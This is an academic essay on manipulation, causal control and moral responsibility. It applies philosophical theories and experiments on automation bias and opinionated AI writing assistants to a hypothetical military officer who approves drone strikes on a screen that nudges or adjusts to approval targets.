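The philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias have tried to distinguish a manipulator from an ordinary earlier cause in causal terms. They start from interventionism, the theory that one thing causes another if changing the first, while leaving everything else alone, would reliably change the second in at least some circumstances. To find out whether a decision caused a theft, we imagine changing only the decision and ask whether the theft would still happen.

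Some causal relations hold up better than others when conditions change, and Deery and Nahmias call this *invariance*. Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, divide it into reliability and stability. De Marco and Cyr explain reliability with the example of a world-class darts player. She aims at the triple twenty and hits it, and if she had aimed at the bullseye, she would probably have hit that. Where she aims predicts where the dart lands for many different targets, which isn't true of a beginner.

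A causal link is stable to the extent that it would still hold if the surroundings were different. Suppose two people die of gunshot wounds far from any hospital, one shot in the heart and the other in the leg. Both shots caused a death. But if an ambulance had been nearby, the person shot in the leg might have lived, so the link between shot and death is less stable for the leg wound.

Let Y be an action, X the person's decision, W some earlier cause, and C the background conditions. On Deery and Nahmias's definition, X has a stronger invariance relation to Y than W has if and only if both of these are true:

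1. With C held fixed, the relation between X and Y predicts Y under a wider range of changes to X than the relation between W and Y does under changes to W.
2. The relation between X and Y predicts Y across a wider range of relevant changes to C.

The *causal source* of an action is the earlier cause with the strongest relation to it. Deery and Nahmias hold that a person is free and responsible only if the source lies in their own psychology, though in places they say only that a source outside it reduces responsibility.

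In one version of Diana's story, she creates a zygote that will become a man called Manny, so that thirty years later he will find a wallet containing $500 and keep the money. Danny does the same in the same kind of deterministic world, but his parents conceived him in the usual way. Suppose the circumstances were slightly different, and just after Manny decided to take the money, his sister texted him that she had landed on Mars. He would be so proud that he would forget the wallet and walk away, so his decision would not produce the theft. But Diana would have foreseen the message and made the zygote differently, so that the theft still happened. Her decision therefore has a more stable relation to the theft than Manny's does, and she is its source. Nobody like Diana planned Danny's theft, so its source is his own decision.

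If this is right, determinism does not make the distant past the source of our actions. A remote event may be part of what caused the officer's approval, but it would have led to a different outcome if the surroundings had been slightly different. The order of the buttons is also a weak cause. Moving "approve" to the bottom would probably leave most verdicts unchanged, and a school in the footage could lead the officer to refuse whatever the order.

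Deery and Nahmias further argue, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* (2023), that determinism doesn't imply that perfect prediction is possible, so determinism alone gives us no reason to believe in a manipulator like Diana. De Marco and Cyr reply that manipulators don't need perfect prediction, since people form and carry out long-term plans all the time without it. This reply is fair, and it matters for real institutions. A commander who could get the wanted verdict nineteen times out of twenty would have a great deal of control over the officer without supernatural knowledge.

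### The mafia boss and the assassin

The main weakness of the proposal is that one person's decision can be more reliably related to an outcome while another person's is more stably related to it. In Tierney and Glick's example, a mafia boss hires an assassin to kill an enemy, and the assassin decides to poison the enemy's dinner on a Thursday. The assassin's decision is more reliably related to the murder, because the assassin could have chosen many other days and methods, and each choice would have changed when or how the enemy died. The boss's decision is more stably related to the murder. Rain or a cold might deter someone who killed for fun, but not someone with a contract, and the boss could hire another assassin if the first failed.

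Neither decision does better than the other on both conditions, so on a strict reading neither is the source and neither person is responsible, which is absurd. If we use stability to choose between them, the assassin escapes responsibility. Tierney and Glick add the example of a driver who crashes because he is carelessly distracted and there is a pothole in the road. The pothole might be the more stable cause, but it doesn't excuse the driver.

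We could say instead that both decisions are sources, perhaps to different degrees. Tierney and Glick find this plausible for the murder, but they point out that it undermines the original reply to manipulation arguments. If sourcehood comes in degrees, Manny is as much a source of his theft as Danny is of his, because their decisions are equally strongly related to their thefts. Diana's decision may be more strongly related to Manny's theft than his own decision is, but that doesn't make his own decision any less related to it.

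The proposal therefore has serious problems as a theory of responsibility, but it is more useful for comparing degrees of influence. Stability is a good measure of how far a controller could get the same result despite obstacles, and reliability is a good measure of how finely the controller could choose between results. The boss has more stability and the assassin has more reliability. There is no reason to expect one person to have the most of both.

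### What the manipulator intended

Other philosophers put more weight on the manipulator's intentions. Robyn Waller holds that a person deserves less blame or praise for an action if someone else effectively intended it and brought it about by intervening, unless the person arranged for someone else to intend it. Ernie therefore deserves less blame than his unmanipulated double, Bernie. But if a friend tells Carl that he is cranky and should have a chocolate bar, and he eats one, Waller's conditions apply to him too. She accepts that the reduction in blame or praise may be very small. De Marco and Cyr reply that her conditions cannot explain why it should be small for Carl and large for Ernie.

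Eric Barnes holds that full freedom requires the possibility of creativity, meaning that in at least one nearby possible world, perhaps the actual one, the person acts in a way their community has not communicated to them. Barnes counts Diana as part of Ernie's community because she directly shapes his development. De Marco and Cyr find it hard to see how she communicates anything by assembling a zygote.

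Marcela Herdova proposes that Ernie is Diana's tool. She lists typical signs that one person is using another as a tool, without claiming that any of them is necessary. The user secretly ensures that the other person acts in certain ways, and has an interest in their doing so. The other person would not have acted in those ways otherwise, and would have done something else if the user had wanted it. The user bypasses or shapes the other person's reasoning to suit the user's ends, and the relationship isn't mutual. The more of these signs are present, the more freedom or responsibility the person being used loses. Several are present when a commander can dictate an officer's verdicts, but few are when an officer finds "approve" at the top of a list.

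De Marco and Cyr test these views with manipulators who make mistakes. In one case, psychologists mean to change a woman called Hallie, but they have the wrong address and change Sally instead. Sally then kills her neighbour, which nobody planned. In another, Sally kills George as planned, then kills a second neighbour who saw her disposing of the body. The psychologists neither intended nor foresaw the second killing. If Sally has an excuse for the planned murder, she surely has one for the unplanned killings too, but Waller's and Barnes's conditions don't cover them, and few of Herdova's signs are present.

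Luck causes similar trouble for views on which control requires skill or a stable causal connection. In one example, a novice neurosurgeon gives Nelida a murderer's values by pure luck. Most of his later patients die, and the survivors end up with odd results such as an obsession with petting penguins. Because his decision had only a fragile connection to Nelida's crime, Deery and Nahmias's test counts her own decision as the source of the crime, but De Marco and Cyr think she is no more responsible than Sally.

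In another pair of cases, Mac is driving with a machine that can change people's values by radio signal. He hits a rumble strip, and a coffee cup falls on the button while the machine happens to be pointing at Claudia, who is asleep on a passing bus. She goes home and kills her neighbour. In the first version, Claudia is a stranger to Mac. In the second, she was his next target, and he would have changed her values at her house if the accident hadn't done it first. Deery and Nahmias's theory seems to make Claudia the source of the killing in the first version and Mac the source in the second. It is odd that her responsibility should depend on where Mac was driving, though it makes sense that his control does, because in the second version he could have made sure of the result, and in the first he had no idea that Claudia existed.

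The oldest objection to all these views comes from natural forces such as Natalie's storm, which have no intentions. Xiaofei Liu accepts what the views imply about a related case. Random radio signals from a machine that nobody designed influence Plum's character and thoughts, and he kills White, though he still reasons like an ordinary person. Liu holds that Plum is as responsible as anyone else in a deterministic world. De Marco replies that Plum's responsibility depends on whether the signals suddenly replaced values that had ruled out murder or only nudged him now and then.

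De Marco and Cyr conclude that views based on bypassing deal better with mistakes, luck and storms, while views based on the manipulator deal better with Ernie's case. They don't think this rules out either approach, since every existing view has some consequence that people find hard to believe. But their cases count strongly against treating "someone else controlled this person" and "this person has an excuse" as the same claim. Natalie loses control of herself without anyone else gaining it, and Frank is still responsible even though, in one sense, he is under someone's control. So even if the regress argument showed that someone controlled the officer, it would still have to show that this controller had affected the officer's ability to decide.

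### Whose process is it?

In Pereboom's first case, neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum reason selfishly. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, makes the much stronger claim that Plum doesn't decide anything at all in this case.

His argument begins with the theory that what a person does is intentional only if their mental states cause it in the right way. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a famous example of the wrong way. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. The climber's desire and belief caused the fall, but he didn't drop the man on purpose.

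A causal chain can also go wrong by running through another person's intentions. In an example by Christopher Peacocke, a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions from his brain and chooses to produce the motor impulses needed to carry them out. The man moves as he meant to, but it is up to the neurophysiologist whether he moves. Buckareff thinks the button case has the same structure. Plum intends to make up his mind, but the neuroscientists, rather than Plum, guide the process and make sure he decides the way they want.

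Determinism involves no such takeover. Buckareff compares the manipulators to an antidote, which turns a poisoning into a different kind of process by introducing new causal powers. In Pereboom's fourth case, nobody introduces new causal powers. Plum's own capacities guide his deliberation throughout, and determinism means only that each stage makes the next one necessary. Not every outside component takes over, either. A device that replaces damaged brain tissue and has no goal of its own could help Plum make decisions that would still be his.

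The comparison with Peacocke's example seems strained. Peacocke's neurophysiologist decides whether each movement takes place. Pereboom's neuroscientists act only once, before Plum starts deliberating, and leave the weighing of reasons to him. They know how he will decide, but it is hard to believe that he isn't deciding. Buckareff also limits his argument to direct manipulation, so Pereboom could start his own argument with the case in which neuroscientists programmed Plum at birth. Buckareff admits this, but suspects that Pereboom's argument would then lose much of its intuitive force.

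His account does help with milder influences. Pereboom mentions that people may become more selfish for a while after hearing their team has lost. Buckareff says they still guide their own deliberation, since nobody is steering it towards a particular result. The designer who hopes for quick approvals is a harder case, because he or she does have a result in mind. But the designer cannot guarantee it, and the officer still works through the footage. The designer would take over the process only if the screen responded to what the officer does.

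### Does control pass down a chain?

Even if each person in a chain controls something about what the next person does, the person at the top may not control what happens at the bottom. For example, a commander may control when a driver starts work, and the driver controls the steering wheel. The commander still doesn't control each turn of the wheel, because the driver's steering depends on the road and the driver's own judgment as well as on the commander's orders.

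The person at the top of a chain of influence can have little power over the result even when each link is likely to pass on their aim. Imagine that a minister who wants faster approvals tells a general, who tells the commander, who tells a contractor, who tells the interface designer, whose screen influences the officer. Suppose that each of these five links passes on the aim with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and that the aim has no other route to the officer. The chance that it arrives is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. With ten such links it would be about 11 per cent.

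Now suppose the minister has someone check every link and try once more, with the same chance of success, wherever the aim was lost. A link then fails only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so each link works 96 per cent of the time and the whole chain about 82 per cent. The chain is as long as before, so the improvement comes from monitoring and correction, which also separate Yaffe's manipulator from mere bad luck. Our ancestors can't check what became of their teaching, so their wishes pass down something more like the first chain, with many more links.

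Someone's aim can influence a particular decision without giving them control over it. The minister wants speed and may never have heard of the house being targeted. To control tonight's strike, the minister would need to be able to have it refused as well as approved.

### A fixed screen and one that adjusts

Suppose the officer reviews 200 recommended strikes in an ordinary week, 10 of which are unsound. On the first system, a designer has put "approve" at the top of the screen and never changes it. The officer refuses the 10 unsound strikes and approves the other 190, or 95 per cent. On the second system, the army has set a target approval rate of 95 per cent. If the officer falls short, the software can move warnings, shorten the review time or reorder the cases until the officer reaches the target. In an ordinary week the officer reaches it without any adjustment, so the two systems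 produce the same record.

Then a faulty sensor makes 100 of the 200 recommendations unsound. With the fixed screen, an officer who notices the fault can refuse all 100, lowering the approval rate to 50 per cent. With the adjusting screen, that drop triggers changes that continue until the rate returns to 95 per cent. If the changes work, 190 strikes go ahead, at least 90 of them unsound.

The fixed screen influences the officer, while the adjusting screen is part of a system that controls the approval rate. Nobody could learn this difference from the records of the ordinary week, just as nobody could tell from Frank's choice that a neuroscientist was standing by. To find it, one has to ask what would happen if the officer began to decide differently.

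Dennett's definition requires a controller to want something, which suggests that the person who set the target, rather than the adjusting software, controls the officer. Buckareff similarly thinks that a device can carry out its designer's intentions by proxy. Yaffe allows that a robotic tutor could track a pupil's responses without having any intention. Whether the controller is the person or the software makes little practical difference to the officer, who receives the corrections either way. But it matters to the regress argument, because tracing a target that somebody set can lead back to a controller, whereas tracing a series of mere influences need not.

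Even here, the officer may keep some control. The target concerns the rate, so the officer may still choose which 10 strikes to refuse, and the family in the house could be alive because of that choice. Similarly, the mafia boss decides that somebody will die, but the assassin decides when and how, and can also turn the job down. The exclusion premise holds only when the higher controller would cancel every difference that the lower person's decision could make. A commander who sets a tempo wouldn't do this, though one who reversed each refusal within seconds would come close.

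### How a decision with causes can control an action

Even without a rival controller, one might doubt that a decision with earlier causes controls anything. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers a test that doesn't require a decision to be free of causes. An agent has causal control over an action if the agent's intention is the *difference-making cause* of it, which means that two things are true:

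1. Without the intention, the agent would not have performed the action.
2. With the intention, in other similar circumstances, the agent would also have performed it.

List's example is voting "yes" in a committee by raising an arm. Without the intention to vote yes, the arm would have stayed down. With it, the arm would also have gone up in similar circumstances, such as if the chair had called the vote a minute later. The brain carries out the intention, but the exact state of every neuron is too fine-grained to explain the vote as well, because many slightly different brain states would have raised the same arm.

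The officer's intention to approve the strike passes this test. Without it, the officer would not have pressed "approve" and the missile would not have launched. With it, the strike would have gone ahead even if the screen had been a different colour. The grandmother's lessons don't pass. They were also part of the officer's past on the nights when the officer refused, so their presence doesn't determine which button the officer presses.

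List agrees that free will would be impossible if it required control over everything that shaped a person's personality, preferences and beliefs. He thinks ordinary judgments of responsibility require much less. A judge distinguishes a premeditated crime from harm done by a sleepwalker, although neither the criminal nor the sleepwalker chose their past. List's test for control doesn't depend on the judge's practice, which sceptics about desert will question.

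The test has a limit, because Sally passes it too. Her intention made the difference to George's death, even though psychologists had implanted the values behind it. Control over an action therefore doesn't guarantee control over how one came to intend it. We can test for that earlier control in the same way, by asking whether the officer's intention varies with the evidence. With the fixed screen, the officer would have refused if a school had been visible. With the adjusting screen in the week of the faulty sensor, the officer still acts as intended, but the intention no longer depends on what the footage shows. This is a real loss of control, caused by a target that somebody can change.

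## Hidden influence on operators and the evidence for it

The screen that adjusts itself until the officer approves enough strikes is hypothetical, but many researchers have tested whether real software has comparable effects on the people who use or supervise it. Few of them set out to measure control or responsibility as philosophers understand them, so their results need some interpretation. An influence may make people lose their responsiveness to reasons. It may bypass their judgment, as the "snack" messages did with Carl, though he could still resist them. Or it may do neither and only make one choice more likely.

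### What makes an influence hidden

In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence. Their definition separates manipulation from persuasion and threats, since people who hear an argument or a threat normally know that someone is trying to change their mind. But some manipulation is open. A commander who tells a hesitant officer "After everything I've done for your career" is trying to make the officer feel guilty, and the officer may see this and give in anyway.

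Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulators must intend to manipulate. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) contrasts Susser and his colleagues, who emphasise the manipulator's intentions, with Michael Klenk, who emphasises carelessness. An interface designer who never considered how button order might affect users could be a manipulator only on a view like Klenk's.

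Hidden influence can be harmless or even useful. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which sensors measured a car's energy consumption and passed the information to the driver through faint vibrations in the seat and seatbelt. The drivers seem to have driven more economically as a result, including those who said they hadn't noticed any vibrations. If they wanted to save fuel, the hidden influence helped them do so.

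These vibrations are subliminal in the narrow sense that they are strong enough to affect behaviour but too weak for the person to notice. Such stimuli probably can't do much because, according to Bermúdez and colleagues, their effects tend to vanish within a tenth of a second and they seem to trigger actions only in people who already intend to perform them. Carl's subliminal messages are therefore more useful as a thought experiment than as a warning.

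Bermúdez and colleagues propose a broader definition, on which a subliminal technique aims to influence people in ways that are likely to leave them unaware of at least one of the following:

1. that someone is trying to influence them;
2. how the influence works;
3. how it affects their decisions, or the way they form values and beliefs.

This definition covers influences in plain view. In a 2014 experiment, researchers changed the order of the same 30 search results and shifted people's voting preferences by more than 20 per cent, while many of the participants remained unaware of the intervention. They could see the results but not how their order affected them. Similarly, the officer can see the "approve" button but not how its position affects the decision. An army can expose an unnoticed stimulus by making it visible, but the button is already visible, so the officer would have to learn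 what its position does. Even that might not be enough, because nudges can work on people who know about them.

The broad definition also covers much of ordinary life. Few people know how a calm voice or a well-chosen example influences them, and advertisers and teachers use both deliberately. Bermúdez and colleagues can accept this because they don't think every subliminal technique is wrong. They worry about techniques that significantly impair people's ability to form their own values or act on them. This concern seems right, though a layout that nobody chose for its effect could do the same harm without being a technique.

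### Feeling responsible for a crash

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how responsible people feel when software narrows their options. Each of the 274 participants, recruited online, supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten short flight videos. In every video, an alarm signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared on screen. The participant then had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

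Depending on the group, participants could select all six actions, four, two or one. The software greyed out the others as unsafe. A correct action was always available in the first nine rounds. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience at least one.

Afterwards, participants rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7. Those with only one action felt significantly less responsible than any other group. They also felt less knowledgeable about the crash and less strongly that they had caused it. Those with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly from one another. The number of actions did not significantly affect how responsible participants held the software's developer. In their summary, Faas and colleagues report the same for the AI, although their detailed results include a significant difference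 between the groups with one and six actions.

The group with one action also made faster and more accurate decisions. Cutting the options from six to four or two did not significantly improve accuracy. Limiting supervisors to one action was therefore the only restriction that made the drone safer, and also the only one that made them feel less responsible.

These ratings measure how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were. Nobody could have prevented the last crash, yet participants with several options felt more responsible than those with one. This may be partly because those with several options had made more mistakes in earlier rounds and were thinking about the crashes they had caused.

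The experiment also did not test hidden influence, because participants could see the greyed-out actions and knew that the software had ruled them out. They might have felt differently if the software had hidden those actions. The result is still suggestive, because people with two options felt about as responsible as people with six, although the software had already made most of the choice for them. Faas and colleagues worry that designers may be tempted to add pseudo-choices, which leave people feeling responsible without letting them affect the result. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise warn of an illusion of human control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so.

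The participants with one action still responded to reasons, and nothing had bypassed their judgment. They remained engaged and could explain their decisions sensibly, but they had no good alternative to select. They could reject the single action, though this would not save the drone, and participants across all the groups rejected everything in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. An officer who can only approve or refuse has more control than these participants had, because refusing spares the people in the house.

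### Automation bias

People may also fail to use the options they have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, recount a 1992 demonstration in which pilots faced an engine fire in a simulator. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that wasn't burning, and 75 per cent did so, even though cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Only 25 per cent made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

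Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the system without checking evidence they could easily have consulted. In the strong form, they follow it even though they have attended to contrary evidence. Either form can involve doing nothing, as when the altimeter shows a drift in altitude but the pilot does not correct it because no alarm has sounded.

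In an experiment that illustrates the weak form, 120 final-year medical students wrote prescriptions on a simulated system that sometimes gave bad advice. In simple cases, bad advice increased mistaken prescriptions by 65.8 per cent and missed problems by 33.3 per cent, compared with no advice. This was partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake. The experiment doesn't show that they were unable to respond to that information, since many never looked at it. The advice influenced what they paid attention to, and Jovchevski and colleagues reasonably regard failing to look as a kind of negligence when lives are at stake.

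The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. If a little extra effort was enough to stop people from correcting an error, at least some of them were probably capable of correcting it, so the result is better evidence of influence than of lost reasons-responsiveness.

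An operator who has no real opportunity to check the system's output is in a different position. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss reports that Israeli analysts in the Gaza war sometimes spent only a few seconds on targets generated by an AI system called Lavender. If the analysts lacked the time to verify a target or act on what they found, Jovchevski and colleagues would call this wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system rather than blame automation bias for the resulting deaths. By the same reasoning, a commander who sets an impossible tempo can't blame the errors on the officer's bias.

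### Deferring against one's own judgment

Strong automation bias is harder to explain, because the person has seen the evidence. In a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 trained pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples with and without an AI's help. In 67 of the 560 estimates they made with help, they adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. The change improved 29 estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong. Time pressure did not make these harmful changes more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

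Klingbeil and colleagues found a bigger effect in 2024 with a game in which players studied a partner's record and then decided whether to cooperate. Among players who thought the partner very likely to let them down, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, and 44 per cent cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI favoured it. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert made no significant difference.

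The pathologists and players knew that they had received advice, so its influence was not hidden in the simplest sense, but they may not have realised how much weight they gave it. Following the advice may also have been reasonable. Someone who is unsure of their own estimate, and has good reason to think the AI usually does better, may be right to defer to it.

Jovchevski and colleagues reply that people trust a system too much whenever they trust it more than its actual reliability warrants, however unsure they are. They imagine a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant with an irregular income to be creditworthy. An AI rates the applicant as high-risk, and the loan officer defers to it despite knowing that its data contain too few people with such incomes. This is a convincing case of bias because the loan officer knows of a specific weakness that bears on this applicant. A bad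 result alone would not show bias, since a doctor who always follows a system that is right 95 per cent of the time will sometimes be wrong without having trusted it too much. Even the pathologists' record is inconclusive, because the difference between 38 harmful changes and 29 helpful ones could easily be due to chance.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that strong automation bias interferes with people's autonomy. In their example, a radiologist examines a lump in a patient's lung. Its irregular edges and the patient's history of smoking convince the radiologist that it needs investigating, but the software classifies it as benign and the radiologist sends the patient home. The radiologist has acted against their own judgment about this patient. However, a less confident radiologist might sincerely conclude that the software is the better judge, and would then act consistently by following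 it.

For such cases, Jovchevski and colleagues appeal to people's ability to revise their beliefs. One mistake by the software need not reduce anyone's trust in it. But if the software keeps making mistakes and the radiologist's trust never falls, we have reason to doubt that the radiologist is exercising this ability. That would be a loss of reasons-responsiveness, because the radiologist's trust would no longer depend on how well the software works. Trust can also respond to the wrong things. In a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, participants trusted an automated aid more after hearing why it might make errors, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

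The institution may also be at fault. If operators must write a long justification when they disagree with the system but none when they agree, they may stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide. Jovchevski and colleagues think this too undermines autonomy, on theories that require autonomous people to regard themselves as legitimate decision-makers. Those theories are controversial, but the rule also has a simpler fault. It lets officers avoid writing a justification by approving a strike, which gives them a reason to approve it that is unrelated to who is in the house.

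A loss of autonomy need not remove responsibility. An officer who notices children's bicycles outside the house and approves the strike because "the system is usually right" has given a reason to trust the system in general. Investigators can fairly ask why that reason outweighed the bicycles, since the army put an officer there to consider that sort of evidence.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

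Better evidence of unnoticed influence comes from people who write with AI. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an AI assistant set up to favour one side. Independent raters judged that 86 per cent of a sample of its full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side. People who used the assistant were more likely to argue for that side in their posts and to favour it in a survey afterwards. According to Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, only 10 per cent of participants detected the slant when it agreed with their existing opinion, and only 30 per cent when it didn't.

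*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how such an assistant could persuade people. The writers it studied accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. The writers adapted these ideas to their own tone and experiences, which may have made it harder to recognise where the ideas came from. The study does not establish cause and effect, and a more neutral assistant might not persuade anyone.

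If this explanation is right, the writers assessed each idea before accepting it, but the assistant offered them a one-sided set of ideas. It would therefore be misleading to say that the assistant bypassed their judgment. People can respond sensibly to every reason they see and still reach a bad conclusion because they never saw the reasons against it. Software that chose which clips of footage to show the officer could have the same effect.

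Telling people about an influence doesn't always lead them to reject it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI, and another 11,091 read them without knowing which were which. Readers saw the writers as more opinionated, competent, positive and socially privileged when the paragraphs were written with AI. The writers objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even after learning about them.

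Röttger and colleagues measured how the writers came across, not whether their beliefs changed. A writer who knows about a distortion and keeps the text anyway has also made a choice. But the finding still matters for holding operators accountable. An officer who had software write the justification for a strike might appear much more certain than they had been, and the inquiry would then be judging a somewhat different decision from the one the officer made.

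Other experiments suggest that an AI's bias can affect people's own judgment. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about 33 per cent of the trials in which the AI's answer differed from theirs, and in only 0.3 per cent of those in which it matched. Although they usually kept their own answer when the two differed, working with the AI made their judgments more biased than before. In a 2023 experiment by Vicente and Matute that Buijsman and colleagues describe, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making its errors after they lost access to it.

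These lasting effects are the closest the experiments come to bypassing. If the participants absorbed the bias without ever considering it, the AI bypassed their judgment. But they may have judged the AI to be reliable and learned its errors as a result. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, participants who trusted the AI more made more errors, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

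However, people don't absorb everything an AI produces. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) compared reactions to biased statements about men and women from Google's autocomplete with reactions to unbiased ones. When participants did not know where the statements came from, they agreed more with the unbiased ones, which may be a sign of awareness or even resistance. The study measured agreement, not whether anyone's views changed. Its result is compatible with Jakesch's, since a crude stereotype is easier to recognise than a steady slant in otherwise sensible suggestions.

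### From a group to one operator

Most of these results are averages, and the same average can result from very different effects on individuals. Suppose that a new layout raises the share of unsound strikes that officers approve from 10 to 15 per cent. It might have made every officer slightly less careful, or it might have left about one officer in eighteen unable to notice any warning and the rest unaffected. Both effects would produce the same average, but only the second would eliminate any officer's responsiveness to warnings.

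We can sometimes work out from an average how likely it is that an influence made the difference in a particular case. If the layout never prevents a mistake, 10 of every 15 wrong approvals would have happened without it, so the chance that the layout made the difference to any one of them is a third. On the same assumption, the automated checklist made the difference for about 67 per cent of the pilots who shut down the wrong engine ((75 − 25)/75). For the players who cooperated on an AI's advice against their own judgment, the figure is about 86 per cent ((44 − 6)/44).

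These are large effects, but they don't show that anyone lacked control. More than half of the players who distrusted their partner and received the same advice did not follow it. Those who followed it may have been equally able to refuse, since an influence can change a decision without making the alternatives impossible.

To learn about one officer, the army would have to test them individually. It could present simulated cases at the usual pace and on the usual screen, include some recommendations it knows are unsound, and vary the strength and prominence of the evidence against them. An officer who catches every visible school but misses every warning on the second screen has a specific weakness that a group average could not show. This would be a practical version of Fischer and Ravizza's test for reasons-responsiveness.

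### Autonomy within a skill

Buijsman and colleagues describe what operators stand to lose as domain-specific autonomy, the capacity to govern one's own actions within a particular area of skill. The officer could be fully autonomous in choosing friends or a religion without being autonomous in reviewing strikes. This kind of autonomy requires competence in the area and values that are the person's own.

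Competent people know when to rely on a tool and when to question it. Radiologists know that a scan will be inaccurate if the patient doesn't hold their breath, so they pause it when that happens. AI systems usually give no comparable sign of failure, and may express high confidence when they are badly wrong, so users tend to keep trusting them when they should be suspicious. Users may also fail to develop their own skills. In one experiment, students gave better feedback on each other's work with an AI's help, but their feedback became shorter and more generic once they lost that help.

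Buijsman and colleagues suggest that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise they can't judge whether it fits who they are. Awareness is not sufficient, since Sally noticed her new desire to kill George as soon as she woke up, but it is more plausible as a necessary condition. Buijsman and colleagues also predict that small, unnoticed shifts will accumulate over years of using AI, but the evidence for this is thin. The experiments followed people for a short time and concerned opinions about social media and errors in classifying images. They don't show whether software could produce a far more serious change, such as a change in how much an officer cares about killing children.

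### Designing for better judgment

The first remedy Buijsman and colleagues propose is to give people a task of their own, because people are bad at watching for rare errors in a task that an AI is doing for them. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI examined the images independently, and the patient was sent for further tests if either flagged a problem. This took less work and detected more cancers than the usual arrangement with two radiologists. An army could similarly have the officer search the footage for civilians before seeing the software's recommendation, and hold the strike if either flagged a problem.

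Their second remedy is to provide what philosophers call defeaters, information that gives someone reason to doubt a conclusion. The software could warn the officer that a house is unlike anything in its training data, or point out contrary evidence. NarxCare, an American system that estimates whether a patient may be addicted to opioids, can include painkillers the patient bought for a pet in its estimate. A note that a vet had prescribed them would help the doctor discount the warning. Buijsman and colleagues expect defeaters to improve people's judgment, but admit that there is little evidence yet. Jovchevski and colleagues add that people may start to ignore defeaters if there are too many.

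Buijsman and colleagues report that current explanations of an AI's reasoning do not make users any better at rejecting wrong outputs, and Jovchevski and colleagues cite work in which explanations sometimes made automation bias worse. Accountability looks more promising. Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer errors of both action and omission when they knew beforehand that they would be held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Holding operators responsible can therefore make them more responsive to reasons, a benefit that even a sceptic about basic desert could welcome. Regular practice without the AI may also preserve operators' skills, as it does for pilots.

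Another remedy is to slow people down so that they reflect. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend "Reflection Machines", which ask users why the system might have made a recommendation and what else could explain the evidence. The regress argument applies here too, since someone has to design the questions, and biased questions could mislead the officer just as a biased recommendation could. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that people are less likely to defer to a tool that asks questions than to one that gives answers. That is probably true, but *Reactive Writers* suggests that choosing what people think about can powerfully influence them even when they judge each idea for themselves.

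Influencing the officer's attention is not the same as controlling the decision. An officer who is asked "Could there be children in the house?" can check and find that the answer is no. A fixed list of questions could still leave out an important one, so the officer should also be free to raise others.

None of this will help much if the officer has no time to think or suffers for disagreeing. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that users of their tools need at least a little time for reflection. Doctors who prescribe more opioids than NarxCare recommends risk being labelled "overprescribers" and losing their licence. A doctor facing that risk may follow the system even when they clearly see that it is wrong about a patient.

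## Whether meaningful human control stops the regress

An army that gives its officer more time, a better screen and individual tests still needs to know how much control is enough. The best-known standard comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who adapted Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control to people who act through machines. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. If people who have been shaped by others can still meet these conditions, the search for someone in control can stop with those people.

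### Why the account builds on compatibilism

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose a compatibilist theory partly because it suits their problem. In their view, libertarians base responsibility on a special human power to escape the influence of causes, so they must say that responsibility disappears whenever people delegate a decision to a machine. Sceptics see no relevant difference between human actions and natural events, so their view would leave designers with nothing to preserve. Older compatibilists such as Hobbes and Hume thought it enough that an action came from the person's own desires and character. But that is also true of many things that people with severe mental disorders do, and we don't hold them responsible. Present-day compatibilists avoid this problem by requiring a capacity for rational control.

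This seems unfair to both rivals. A libertarian can say that a commander who freely deploys a weapon is responsible for what it does, even though the weapon has no freedom. Pereboom, a sceptic, thinks that people can respond to reasons and answer for their decisions, so he too would want systems that let them do both.

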